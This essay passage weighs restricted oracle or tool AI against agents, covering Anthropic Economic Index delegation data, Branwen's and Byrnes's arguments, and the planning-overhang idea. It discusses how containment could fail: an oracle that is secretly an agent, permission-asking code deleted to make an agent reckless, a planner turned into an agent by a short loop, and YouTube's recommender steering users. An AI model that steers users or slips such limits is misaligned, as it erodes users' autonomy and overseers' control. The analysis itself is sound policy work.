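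Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, measures how much of a task they hand over. The June 2026 report calls a conversation automated if Claude completes the task with little or no input from the user. This covers both a single instruction, such as "translate this document", and a loop of small corrections. According to the trade publication PPC Land, 53 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 were collaborative, so at most 47 per cent were automated. Businesses that build Claude into their own software hand over more. Anthropic's September 2025 report classed 77 per cent of their uses as automated. That share has since fallen sharply, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

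A task can be fully automated and still leave Claude little to decide. In translation, for example, the original text largely determines the answer. The June report therefore scores how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 to 5. Tasks in Claude Code score 0.37 points higher on average than those in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two-thirds of that gap arises because people delegate more to Claude Code even on the same kinds of task. For a blog post, the median chat takes 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session contains one human prompt. The overall gap persists when both products run the same model, which suggests that people delegate more when a product is built for delegation.

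But there is also evidence that people don't simply stop taking part as they gain experience or as the work becomes more valuable. Anthropic's March 2026 report found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newcomers to hand over a task with a single instruction. The June report found that users took 1.53 times as many turns on work associated with the best-paid third of occupations as on work associated with the worst-paid third.

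None of these studies offered users a system limited to facts and consequences, so they can't show how many would accept one. Such a system's biggest commercial problem may be that people mix requests for facts with requests for advice. A keeper who asks how much rain to expect will often ask next where to set the gate. If only one product answers both questions, the keeper has little reason to use the restricted one, even for the forecast.

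### When a forecast is enough

A restricted system loses much less when someone else has to act anyway. In one of Branwen's examples, an AI predicts which chemical structures would make useful drugs, and doctors run the trials. If people take a month to choose a candidate and the trials last six years, letting the AI choose would save little more than 1 per cent of the time, so the quality of the prediction matters far more than how quickly people read it.

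Forecasts are also useful to people who want different things. The town, the farmers and the keeper can all use the same estimate of tonight's rain, even if they disagree about where to set the gate. If a public weather service issued instructions instead of forecasts, it would have to settle that disagreement for everyone, and many of its users would prefer the forecasts.

Another natural use is checking actions that others propose, as in Claude Code's auto mode and Bengio's guardrail. Branwen's objection about slow intermediaries doesn't apply, since no person reads the estimate. Demand for checkers should grow as companies use more agents. But a checker restricts only one part of the system, and the agent it supervises still chooses plans and carries them out.

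### Whether competitors could agree to stop

Branwen thinks that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, and that any restriction on agents will therefore be unstable. He allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents. Evidence from markets partly supports him. In Anthropic's March report, automated trading and market operations had at least doubled their share of Claude's business traffic in three months. But the category includes proposing investments and informing traders, so the increase doesn't show that Claude was placing trades.

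Competition can also turn a tool into something like an agent without anyone deciding to build one. Branwen points out that YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to consider the later effects of its recommendations. One of the new system's developers said in 2019 that the change was the site's largest single improvement in two years, because "We can really lead the users toward a different state". In this report's terms, YouTube gained by adding outcome selection to recommendations that already had a lot of influence. Branwen suspects that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, has changed in a similar way. If Google keeps whichever version of the display attracts more use, it is selecting routes and designs for their effect on drivers.

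Steve Byrnes takes a different view of competition in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He assumes that researchers have solved the technical problem and can build oracles that are capable, honest and not manipulative, and argues that stopping at oracles would make an agreement easier to keep. In his view, however safe a design people develop, there will always be a more powerful and less safe one to tempt somebody. People will therefore have to agree to stop somewhere, and oracles could already provide many of the benefits of advanced AI.

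He gives two reasons for drawing the line there. A rogue employee could probably make a cautious agent reckless by deleting the code that makes it ask for permission, while an oracle might take more work to convert. The rule would also be simple. Advanced AI systems could do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen", which outside auditors might be able to verify. A rule that allowed agents with low enough impact would lead to endless disputes about what counted as low enough. If the oracles weren't powerful enough, people could ask them how to build better ones.

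Byrnes described his confidence as low, and in 2022 he added that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking. His rule's simplicity is still an advantage, because an inspector can look for a network connection more easily than for a hidden plan query. But the rule restricts only how answers leave the machine, so people can still ask for plans, policies and programs and read them on the screen. Byrnes's proposal to ask oracles how to build their successors depends on plan queries. A rule that allowed only facts and consequences would remove more of the system's influence over what people do, but auditors would have to decide whether to allow questions like "Is half open the best setting?"

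The barrier to misuse also looks lower than it did when he wrote. Somebody can make a system that displays good plans into the core of an agent by adding a short loop, as the sluice program showed. A commenter on the post wrote that having a person technically in the loop may make little difference in practice. The commenter also expected companies to insist that each profitable upgrade was still narrow AI, which would make even a simple rule hard to apply.

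Another commenter objected that nobody knows how to build an oracle that isn't secretly an agent. Byrnes replied that he had deliberately assumed such an oracle was possible. He was answering only people who thought oracles weren't worth researching because nobody would use them. "Impossible" is too strong as a general claim, since route planners and systems that pick one entry from a short list are already restricted. The open problem is to restrict a system with broad abilities while keeping most of what makes it useful. Even a developer who solved that problem might have no way to stop customers from connecting the system's answers to a motor.

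### Planning ability that later agents could use

Capable planners that never act might also make later agents more dangerous. In the past, people could reasonably expect the first goal-directed agents to plan badly. Those agents would fail visibly and improve slowly, which would give researchers time to respond. But if excellent planners already exist, a mediocre agent can get its plans from one. Suppose an agent on its own finds the right gate setting on 20 per cent of nights, and a planner finds it on 95 per cent. The agent's success rate could jump from 20 to 95 per cent on the day it gains access to the planner. This stock of unused ability is sometimes called a planning overhang, by analogy with computing power that accumulates until new software can exploit it.

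One objection to the argument is that people can use the planners too, including to defend themselves. Supporters answer that a human-level planner helps people, who can already plan at that level, less than it helps an agent that couldn't plan at all. This answer is plausible for skills that people have in abundance, but less convincing for planners that surpass people, because then both sides gain something new.

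The argument also treats planning as the main thing an agent lacks. An agent would still need to describe its situation accurately, recognise a bad plan and carry out a good one. The novices in the biology trial had plenty of advice but mostly failed in the laboratory. Companies that run the planners can also refuse suspicious requests or cut off an account, though not when the model is one that anyone can download.

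Some people conclude that developers should speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners, so that agents arrive before there are too many planners. This would bring forward the systems they fear to avoid a sudden jump that may never happen. By 2026, planners and agents had largely developed together. The same Claude models answer questions in a chat window and run for hours in Claude Code, so no large stock of planners has built up ahead of the first agent.

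Restricting planners to facts and consequences would only partly reduce the stock, because an agent, like the keeper, could still assemble a plan from the answers whenever good candidates are easy to think of.
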